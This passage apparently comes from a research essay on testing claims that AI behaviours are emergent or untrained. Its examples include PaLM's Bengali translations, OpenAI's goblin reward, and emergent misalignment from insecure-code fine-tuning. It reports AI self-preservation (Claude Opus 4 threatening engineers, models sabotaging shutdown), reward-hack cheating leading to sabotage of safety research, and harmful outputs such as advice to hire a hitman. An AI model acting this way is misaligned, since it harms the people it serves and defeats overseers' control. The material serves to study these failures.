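Somebody with access to the corpus could check Pichai's claim. A month after the broadcast, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reported how many translations the corpus contained. The researchers used one program to label the language of each word, so that they could find passages mixing English with any of 44 other languages. Another program picked out pairs of sentences within each mixed passage that had nearly the same meaning. They found over 30 million translation pairs, including 43,046 for Bengali and English, although only 0.34% of the passages in the corpus contained a pair.

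The software makes mistakes, so Briakou and colleagues tested the quality of the French pairs by training an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of them. That system scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset. They didn't test the Bengali pairs this way, and they expect their tools to be less reliable for languages with less text. But even if nine in ten of the Bengali pairs were wrong, more than 4,000 would remain, and "never" would still be false. The search also missed translations of single words and phrases.

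Finding examples in the data doesn't prove that the model learned from them. To test whether it did, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models on about 100 billion tokens, then trained them again after replacing the text that contained translations with other bilingual text. The swap affected only 0.5% of the training data. The scores below are BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

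| Model and prompt | With translations | Without | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, no worked examples | 12.5 | 5.1 | 59% |
| 1 billion parameters, five worked examples | 14.8 | 8.9 | 40% |
| 8 billion parameters, no worked examples | 24.0 | 22.2 | 8% |
| 8 billion parameters, five worked examples | 30.4 | 27.4 | 10% |

The accidental translations account for much of the smaller model's ability but relatively little of the larger one's. Even after the researchers removed all the text their tools recognised as non-English, the larger model scored 17.3 without worked examples, though it could translate only languages written in the Latin alphabet. The researchers suspect that it relied on foreign text the tools had missed and on similarities between the languages.

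They didn't retrain PaLM itself. It is more than sixty times the size of their larger model, and two model sizes are too few to extrapolate that far. The experiment is even less informative about Bengali. Before they removed any data, the larger model scored only 2.6 without worked examples on the group of 29 languages that includes Bengali, so it had almost no ability to lose. Pichai was wrong about the data, but it is still unknown how much those 43,046 pairs contributed to PaLM's Bengali.

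### Searching a very large corpus

Rare content is easy to miss and can still be plentiful. Take a corpus of ten trillion tokens in which one part in a million concerns the behaviour:

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000,000

That leaves ten million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels. Yet if the documents are of similar length, someone reading them at random would have to read about three million documents to have a 95% chance of finding even one relevant one. A keyword search is much faster, but it finds only the wording the searcher thought of.

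A report that a search of the training data found nothing should state which data the search covered, how it worked and how rare an example it could have detected. Researchers can test the search's sensitivity by planting a few hundred known examples, in varied wording, and counting how many it recovers. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, because the companies don't publish it.

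### A reward nobody meant to give

Rewards are even harder to inspect from outside, so OpenAI's account of its own mistake is useful. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

The habit was concentrated in responses that used Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The prompt could not be the whole explanation, because mentions of goblins were also becoming more common in conversations without it.

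OpenAI then compared outputs that the model had produced for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI had applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 also contained many mentions of these creatures, and OpenAI thinks that reusing the models' own outputs as training text reinforced the habit.

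Nobody at OpenAI had wanted the model to talk about goblins, so an employee could have said in good faith that nobody trained it to. That would have been right about the goal but wrong about the rewards and the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so the account lacks evidence from a model retrained without the reward. Users could count the model's mentions of goblins, but they couldn't see the reward scores behind them.

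### Cues in the prompt

Outsiders can check much more about prompts. Lu and colleagues studied their effect in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023). In-context learning is another name for few-shot learning. According to Berti and colleagues, the study covered four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) and 22 tasks, and separated the effect of worked examples from the effects of instruction fine-tuning and of prompts that elicit step-by-step reasoning.

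Without worked examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which relies on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests grammar rather than reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposedly emergent reasoning abilities depend on in-context learning, and that instruction fine-tuning raises scores without producing genuine reasoning.

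The result is a good reason to report every score with its prompt. It is weaker evidence that the prompt supplied the ability, since worked examples may mainly clarify what the user wants. Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM to translate from English into Bengali. When they marked the place for the answer with the English word "Bengali", PaLM replied in Bengali only 66.5% of the time. When they used the language's own name in Bengali script, it did so 99.5% of the time, and its score on chrF, a metric based on matching runs of characters, rose from 27.8 to 43.5. One word can't have taught the model Bengali. The low score with the English label came largely from answers in the wrong language, so a test without worked examples can underrate a model.

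Berti and colleagues think the study is out of date because later models do far better on difficult benchmarks. That is a good reason not to apply its numbers to current systems. But the later models' results don't support the no-training claim, because developers gave many of those models extra reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

Cues also matter when the behaviour is misconduct. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise research on human-like misbehaviour in AI for leaving out control experiments. In one of their cases, Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later traced much of this behaviour, which could be taken for self-preservation, to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. As a control, an experimenter could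 state explicitly that shutdown takes priority over the task, then measure whether the sabotage continues. Gupta and colleagues also list role-play as a rival explanation, which an experimenter can test by removing the dramatic details of the scenario.

To run such controls, the experimenter needs the whole prompt, including the parts a product normally hides. OpenAI made this possible in one small case by publishing a command that removes an instruction it had added to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the goblins. Any user can therefore compare Codex with and without the instruction.

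### Stories about misbehaving machines

A model may also learn how an AI is supposed to behave from what people have written about AI. Anthropic gave this explanation after Claude Opus 4, in the company's own tests, sometimes threatened engineers when it learned that they might replace it. Euronews (2026) quotes the company's belief that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic was more cautious in its technical post. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* quotes the post as saying that the model "most likely learned" the behaviour through science fiction. The news site Silicon Canals had presented this explanation as proven, and published a correction in October 2026.

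In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. In one scenario, the AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers or to itself.

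| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. The good behaviour carried over to scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, and guessing between two actions gives a rate of 50%, not 9% or 6%. The evidence that bad stories cause bad behaviour is much weaker. The rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model had only become worse at distinguishing the two actions, and the rate didn't rise on the other scenarios. Filtering lowered the rate, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as hostile discussion, about 9% of the pretraining data in total.

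Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models in the same way and gave them a system prompt that asked for good conduct. After this, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained with added text about good behaviour did so 9% of the time. But the model trained throughout on text about bad behaviour ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. When they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. Data from late in training is therefore especially worth checking when looking for the source of a behaviour.

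The researchers trained each model only once and used no reinforcement learning. In their tests, the models chose between two written options, which is very different from composing a threat while working through a company's email. The study makes Anthropic's explanation plausible for Claude but does not confirm it. The models and data are public, so others can repeat the tests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses a similar method to compare documents about compassion for animals with questions and answers on the same theme.

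### Explained, but still real

Finding a source for a behaviour in the training data refutes one version of the claim that the behaviour was not trained in, but it does not change the behaviour. If Anthropic is right that Claude learned blackmail from novels, knowing this does not help an engineer who receives the threat, and a model that is only playing a villain can still send the email if it has access to an account. Likewise, PaLM's translations are of the same quality whether the model learned from 43,046 accidental examples or from none.

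The source of the behaviour affects the choice of remedy, though the obvious one may not be the best. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI. Knowing the source also gives other developers who train on similar text a reason to test for the behaviour.

Failing to find a behaviour's source in training is weaker evidence that it wasn't trained in than people tend to think. Besides the problem of rare content, models carry habits from one setting into another, as happened with the goblins and with models fine-tuned on insecure code. Someone who searched only the rewards given outside the Nerdy personality would have found no reason for goblins to appear outside it.

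Good behaviour needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic reported that later Claude models never blackmailed anyone in the test. Silicon Canals notes that some of these models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test, in which case the perfect score might partly reflect familiarity with the scenario.

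## Checking whether the behaviour could have been predicted

A behaviour can have a traceable cause and still surprise everyone. OpenAI found the reward that led its models to mention goblins, but only after several models had started doing it. Whether a behaviour is surprising also depends on who makes the forecast, how and when. An engineer may have expected a result that surprises a newspaper reader, and a result that nobody expected in January may be routine by June.

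People who call a behaviour unpredicted may mean that nobody predicted it, that existing methods failed to predict it, or that nobody could have predicted it. Each of these surprise claims is stronger than the one before. The second requires more than showing that nobody tried the methods. Someone has to name them, apply them using only the information available at the time, and show that they gave the wrong answer.

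Anyone making one of these three claims also has to specify what people were trying to predict. A method may predict which prompts a model will misbehave on but not how often it will do so, or the rate of misbehaviour but not the kind. Emergent misalignment, a finding whose name some researchers dispute, shows why these distinctions matter.

### Training on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Every response was code with a security flaw that the text didn't mention. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

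The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband.

To measure this, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions many times. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent answers. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to these questions. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o did so about 20% of the time and the newer GPT-4.1 about 50% of the time.

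Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar misalignment. Jailbreak training, which teaches a model to stop refusing harmful requests, did this without making the model broadly misaligned. When the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, for instance to teach a class, the misalignment mostly went away. The effect therefore depends on the context in which the model supplies insecure code, as well as on the code itself.

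The researchers had selected the eight questions themselves. They also tested the models on 48 preregistered questions, and the rates were lower. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, a referee noted that the rates were around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 had since shown much higher rates on the same questions, and that they had used the 48 to show that the effect did not depend on the original eight. The lower rates confirm that the effect exists, but they also mean that 20% is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

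### Who was surprised

According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers were testing whether fine-tuned models could describe their own habits, not looking for misalignment. The model trained on insecure code rated the security of its code 15 out of 100. It rated its own alignment 40, which led the team to investigate. A simple question therefore gave a warning before anyone had tested the model's broader behaviour, but only after fine-tuning was complete.

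In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who supervised the study, said he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the result. His team had also run a small survey without revealing the result, and respondents did not expect it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) also cites a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict it. This is good evidence that the result surprised people in the field, but it doesn't show that nobody expected it, and it tests people's judgement rather than any formal method.

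One of *Nature*'s referees thought the result should not have surprised anyone. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. The referee argued that a narrow dataset could therefore undo refusal on every topic. Betley and colleagues replied that the behaviour they had found was different from a loss of refusal. The models trained on insecure code still typically refused explicitly harmful requests, yet gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Someone forecasting from the refusal theory would have wrongly expected something like the jailbreak-trained model. The referee also proposed this explanation after learning the result, so it does not count as a forecast.

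A cautious developer might try a dataset on a cheap model before using it on an expensive one, but that wouldn't have predicted the behaviour either. Insecure code had almost no effect on weaker OpenAI models, so the trial would have wrongly suggested that the dataset was safe. Evans suspects that weaker models don't fully understand why it is bad to slip a flaw into a beginner's code.

Other training data also produce the effect, even in small models. Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and found broad misalignment at rates of up to 40%. Anyone who had read the first preprint, from February 2025, therefore had reason by that summer to expect that training on a new set of bad advice would cause broad misalignment.

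Even researchers who expected fine-tuning on harmful data to cause broad misalignment would have struggled to predict how much. According to the *Peer Review File*, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 40% to 51% of the time, depending on the topic, and Qwen3-32B, an open model, did so 5% to 18% of the time. In another 2025 study, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed harmful examples with good ones. Insecure code caused broad misalignment only when it made up at least 75% of the data, but 25% was enough for harmful medical advice.

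The training method also matters. Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned. Evans describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat during realistic coding practice did develop a wide range of bad behaviour, including attempts to sabotage safety research. By then researchers knew about the general effect, but they couldn't tell from it which kinds of cheating would produce it.

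### Predicting which prompts go wrong

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect can be predicted from the original model. As a model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and measure the distance between prompts. Before fine-tuning the model, Li and colleagues found the average position of the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from it. They then fine-tuned the model, and GPT-5.4 scored its answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

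They did this for 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73. This statistic compares two rankings. It is −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Before fine-tuning, the correlation averaged only −0.07, so the test prompts alone do not explain the pattern.

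The rate of misaligned answers depends on the format of the training data and the questions as well as their topic. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in a different format without changing their content, for example turning medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. Changing the format alone cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had already found that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in the form of Python code, including models that had shown no effect with ordinary questions.

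Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the original model's activations contained information about its later behaviour. Their statistical model accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions under cross-validation, which means it was fitted on some questions and tested on others. They also found that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the narrow training data fell. A developer could use this to estimate the effect of further training, but only after training had begun.

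Zhang and colleagues also tested data written by people. They trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. A forecaster who looks only for obviously harmful training data would miss the upvoted set.

### What "predictable" means in these studies

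To get the figure of −0.73, Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and correlated the group averages. Averaging reduces noise, so the relationship looks stronger than it would between individual prompts. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation they report is about −0.72. If harmfulness falls in a straight line with distance and everything else is independent noise, a correlation of −0.72 between averages of 20 prompts corresponds to about −0.22 between individual prompts. Distance would then explain about 5% of the differences in harmfulness between individual prompts. Li and colleagues have published their data, so others can calculate the actual figure.

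They also reported each result for the layer of the network that gave the strongest correlation. A forecaster has to choose the layer before seeing the results. The relationship appears in many layers, so picking the strongest one did not create it, but the correlation of −0.73 is probably stronger than a forecaster would get.

The scoring adds more uncertainty. The researchers scored 200 answers by hand, and their scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the judge's. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is reliable, but it leaves plenty of disagreement about individual answers. Random errors would normally weaken the link between distance and harm, so they can't explain why it appears. Confounding is a bigger problem. In the three advice datasets, which supply eight of the 12 combinations, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, and they also leave more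 room for a harmful answer. Li and colleagues found no such tendency for insecure code, which supplies the other four combinations, so that evidence is less open to this problem.

The method ranks prompts but does not forecast the overall rate. In the main analysis, it uses only the training prompts, not the responses. Replacing the insecure code in the responses with secure code would therefore leave every distance unchanged, even though the misalignment would almost disappear. A developer can use distance to decide which prompts to test first, but not to judge whether the dataset is harmful.

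Distance also failed a harder test, in which Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight original questions. This barely changed the questions' meaning, yet the average harm score for versions of the same question varied by roughly 50 to 75 points, depending on the model. Distance predicted almost none of this variation. A more detailed measure did better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but Li and colleagues had fitted it to scores from the fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues' method has the same limitation. Both methods can help predict a fine-tuned model's answers to new questions, but only after someone has fine-tuned the model and tested it on other questions.

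These results refute the claim that emergent misalignment cannot be predicted at all, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted it in early 2025. Researchers could already measure distances between activations, but they would have had no reason to rank prompts this way unless they suspected that insecure code caused harmful answers.

### Forecasting a rate that depends on the test

A forecast of "20% misaligned answers" means little unless it specifies the questions and the judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) rewrote the judge's instructions and compared the new version with the original on the 48 preregistered questions.

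Domingues and colleagues follow Hao and Andrews in counting only misbehaviour that fine-tuning caused, that lies outside the topic of the training data, and that is not simply a loss of ability. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is:

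shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, an increase from 50% to 60% is a shift of 0.2, because the figure worsened by 10 of a possible 50 percentage points.

On average across these models, the insecure-code dataset produced a rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, so GPT-4o's 20% would have been a very poor prediction. But the training still had an effect, shifting discrimination by 0.18. Model size did not predict the shift either. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, the shift was 0.22 for the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, 0.31 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and almost zero for Qwen3.8 with 27 billion.

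The Qwen result may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left parts of that model's unusual design unchanged. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so chance variation in training could explain some of the other differences.

The original eight questions measure the overall amount of misbehaviour fairly well, but they are much less informative about what kind it is. Their rate had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift. Yet among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer who could forecast the rate perfectly would therefore often still not know whether to watch for lies or for prejudice.

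### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues proposed that narrow training strengthens a character that the model already learned from its pretraining text. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. According to Betley and colleagues, training on tasks such as insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on unrelated prompts. Adjusting such features made misalignment more or less frequent, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation alone. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they should adopt a "bad boy persona".

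The explanation also accounts for why the harm spreads. Evans notes that a character who is malicious about Python but kind about everything else would be very strange, and that pretraining text is unlikely to contain one. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour if researchers add a penalty to the training, but that the general behaviour achieves a lower loss and is more stable when disturbed, which may explain why ordinary training favours it. But both arguments came after the discovery, and the experts in the survey had not drawn that conclusion beforehand.

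One of *Nature*'s referees objected that only a minority of answers were misaligned, too few to show that the model had learned a misaligned persona. The referee also suggested a simpler explanation for the teaching control, that the user's stated purpose provides a harmless context and the model infers nothing about anyone's intentions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the persona framework describes a correlation more than a mechanism.

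To test whether fine-tuning simply switches on an evil persona, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models they had told to be evil. If it does, the two groups should follow the same pattern. The table gives averages for four models on an unfiltered set of prompts.

| How the researchers produced the behaviour | Correlation between distance and harm | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
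| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | 28 |
| A system prompt telling the model to be evil | −0.08 | 50 |
| Eight harmful answers as examples in the prompt | +0.43 | 17 |

Only the fine-tuned models behaved worse in every case on prompts closer to the training data. Li and colleagues conclude that a general evil persona does not explain the effect. However, individual models differed widely from the average of −0.08. With the evil system prompt, the correlation was +0.69 for a Gemma model but −0.66 for an Olmo model, almost the same as Olmo's −0.65 after fine-tuning. Evans also describes a mixture of personas in which the helpful one still appears much of the time. Such a mixture would produce the pattern that Li and colleagues found if the bad persona appeared more often on prompts that resemble the training data. Their test therefore counts against a complete change of character but not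 against a partial one.

Their other objection is more damaging for forecasts. Soligo and colleagues had reported that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment, but Li and colleagues found that this held for medical and financial advice and not for insecure code. When they removed the misalignment direction of an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice from that same model, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. Someone who monitors a new fine-tuned model with a direction taken from an old one may therefore get the wrong answer.

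Domingues and colleagues note that the rival explanations make competing predictions, but that nobody can yet test them against one another because each relies on different models, data and training methods.

### How to test a claim of surprise

Researchers who want to claim that a result was unexpected should record forecasts before they run the experiment. A useful forecast includes the model, the dataset, the questions, the judge, the threshold and a range, such as "between 0% and 2% misaligned answers, with 90% confidence". If researchers ask other people for forecasts, they should include several planned experiments, some with dull outcomes, because asking a single odd question hints that something odd happened. If the result is already known, the best substitute is to search for predictions dated before it and ask people who have not heard about it to predict it.

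Researchers should report the forecasts that came true as well as those that failed. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 unusual fine-tuning datasets, and each has a 5% chance of producing something nobody expected. About five will. If the laboratory publishes only those five, readers will think its models are much harder to predict than they are.

Anyone who claims that existing methods failed to predict a behaviour should name the methods and give their forecasts. For example, a report could say, "A trial on a smaller model showed no misalignment, but the larger model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time." Readers can check that claim and learn not to rely on smaller-model trials as a precaution. If nobody tried any method, the evidence supports at most the claim that nobody predicted the result.

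Anyone who claims that a behaviour is predictable should test their prediction method on cases that weren't used to develop it. New questions for the same fine-tuned model are a weak test, so it is better to hold out whole datasets and models, and to choose the layer, the judge and the threshold before looking at them. The test should include harmless datasets, such as secure code, because a method that predicts the behaviour for every dataset will look successful if every test dataset produces it. The test should also compare the method with a simple guess, such as the average rate in earlier fine-tuning experiments.

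## Checking whether a group behaviour comes from interaction

Developers now often run many copies of a model together as agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message or running code, and sees the results. When a group of agents does something nobody planned, people call the behaviour emergent. This use is close to what Anderson and Hopfield had in mind.

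Groups of agents also suit the older meaning in practice, because each agent is a complete program that can run by itself. Researchers can compare the group with its members, and the comparison can show that a behaviour does not come from interaction. They cannot do the same with a neural network's artificial neurons, because a single neuron cannot attempt a task such as translating Bengali.

### What the claim needs

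Showing that a group behaviour comes from interaction requires a measure that describes the group, such as whether all its members use the same word. A total, such as the number of thefts, may only add up what each agent would have done without interacting.

Researchers also have to test each agent alone, with the same model and prompt, because copies of one model tend to give similar answers and so can agree without any contact.

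A third condition keeps the group but stops the agents from interacting. Experimenters can block the messages between agents, or replace them with messages saved from another run so that each agent still reads the same amount of text. If neither is practical, an analyst can shuffle the recorded data to break the links between agents and check whether the pattern remains.

All of this has to be repeated over multiple runs. Agents in a group influence one another, so a run with 24 agents is only one observation of a group. Even if a group is equally likely to settle on either of two words, a single run will always look like a preference for the word the group settled on.

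### A naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of agents can agree on a name without a leader. Each group had 24 copies of one model. The software repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five games. Its prompt described a game with one partner, did not mention a larger group and offered no reward for wider agreement.

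The researchers used four models, three from Meta's Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 20 to 40 runs for each. With every model, the groups came to agree on a single letter. Groups of up to 200 agents did so too, at a similar speed.

If 24 agents each picked one of ten letters at random, they would all agree about once in 10²³ attempts, so interaction clearly matters here. But when the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on A, which lone agents also overwhelmingly preferred. That agreement needs little or no interaction, and someone who watched only the groups could not have told the two cases apart.

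More surprisingly, groups of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M over repeated runs of games with two letters, Q and M, even though the model chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias to how agents respond to their memories. The table shows what a Llama 3.1 agent does after two games. If the model treated the letters alike, the two columns of percentages would match.

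| The agent's first two games | Chance it now picks M | Chance it picks Q when Q and M are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Played M and failed, then played Q and failed | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q and failed | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Played Q and failed, then matched on M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The chance of picking M on the third move, averaged over these eight histories, is 56.3%. Agents then meet M and succeed with it more often, so the preference grows until the whole group uses M.

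The table shows that the usual description of this as collective bias without individual bias is only partly right. A single agent treats the letters differently once it has a history, and a researcher could discover this by giving a lone agent an invented record of two failures. The lone agents seemed unbiased because the test gave them an empty memory. The interaction claim still holds, since the games between agents create the histories and amplify a small asymmetry into a consensus. But a good test of lone agents should include the kinds of history that a group would give them.

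The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Because the other agents kept the same model and instructions, the change in convention is good evidence that their behaviour depended on their partners.

### Could the agents have known the game?

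Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may only be repeating their training data. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it, though fewer could predict how the game would end for the whole group. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the matching word after a success, so the agent's reuse of that word is trivial.

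In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models took the game to have only two players. An agent that always repeated its first successful word would make wider agreement harder, because different pairs start with different words. They also point out that a model following a memorised script towards agreement would not abandon an established convention when a minority pushed for another.

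The critique of the no-training claim is reasonable. The agents may well have learned from published research to repeat what works, and the prompt rewards them for matching, so "spontaneous" is a generous description. The interaction claim still holds, because 24 separate agents can't work out which letter to choose just from knowing the rules of a coordination game.

### Measuring coordination

It is harder to tell whether agents have taken up complementary roles than whether they have agreed on a word. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for such roles in a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react in the same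 way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to react differently from one another.

Riedl measures synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but none provides alone. One of his tests compares how well the group's current state predicts its next state with how well the individual agents predict it:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)]

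V is the group's error, the distance between the total and the target. X₁ to Xₙ are the individual guesses, each adjusted for an equal share of the target. I(A; B) is the mutual information, which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, in bits.

Suppose two agents each say "high" or "low" at random, but whether they agree stays the same from round to round. If the group's state is whether they agree, knowing it now gives one bit about the next round, while knowing what only one agent said gives nothing. S is therefore 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. Now suppose both agents always say the same word, they never change it, and that word is the group's state. Each agent alone now gives the full bit, so S is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. Because duplicated information lowers S, the score can be negative even when there is real synergy.

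To check whether a positive score could arise without coordination, Riedl shuffled the recorded guesses instead of cutting contact between the agents in the experiment. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved the agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts: the plain rules, the rules with a made-up personality for each agent, and personalities with an added instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the test individually at the 5% significance level, though about 5% would be expected to pass by chance. The combined results of all the groups, however, had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. These results can both occur if many groups deviate slightly in the same direction, but the evidence would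 then apply to groups on average and not identify any particular group as synergistic.

The prompts had a clearer effect on another measure, how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. This measure averaged about zero with the first two prompts and was clearly positive on average with the third. The agents coordinated with each other, but they did so because of a sentence in the prompt, so the behaviour would pass a test for interaction but fail a test for whether it arose without prompting.

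None of this shows that a group does better than one agent, because Riedl did not compare the two. In his preliminary runs, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. The three prompts also led to similar success rates, and synergy predicted success only in combination with redundancy, the information that agents share. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents Riedl's work as a way to test whether groups are more than the sum of their parts. The method is well suited to that question, but so far the evidence comes from a single game.

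### Emergence World

Emergence AI, a US company that, according to Tech Monitor, builds AI agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses, has made much more dramatic claims. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which the company set up to run for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

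Each agent had a role, such as scientist, explorer, conflict mediator or resource strategist, and more than 120 tools. The tools let it walk around, write blog posts, vote on laws and pay other agents, but also punch or rob them and set fire to buildings. Agents constantly lost energy, needed credits to recharge, and died if their energy ran out.

The crime counts in the second column below come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own post about the study. The counts in the third column come from a program that Akkil and colleagues used to label every action. That program also counted lies, failed attempts and mentions of crimes.

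| Town | Crimes in the company's post | Violations flagged by the program | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 29 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 1,018 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 414 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 600 | 3 |

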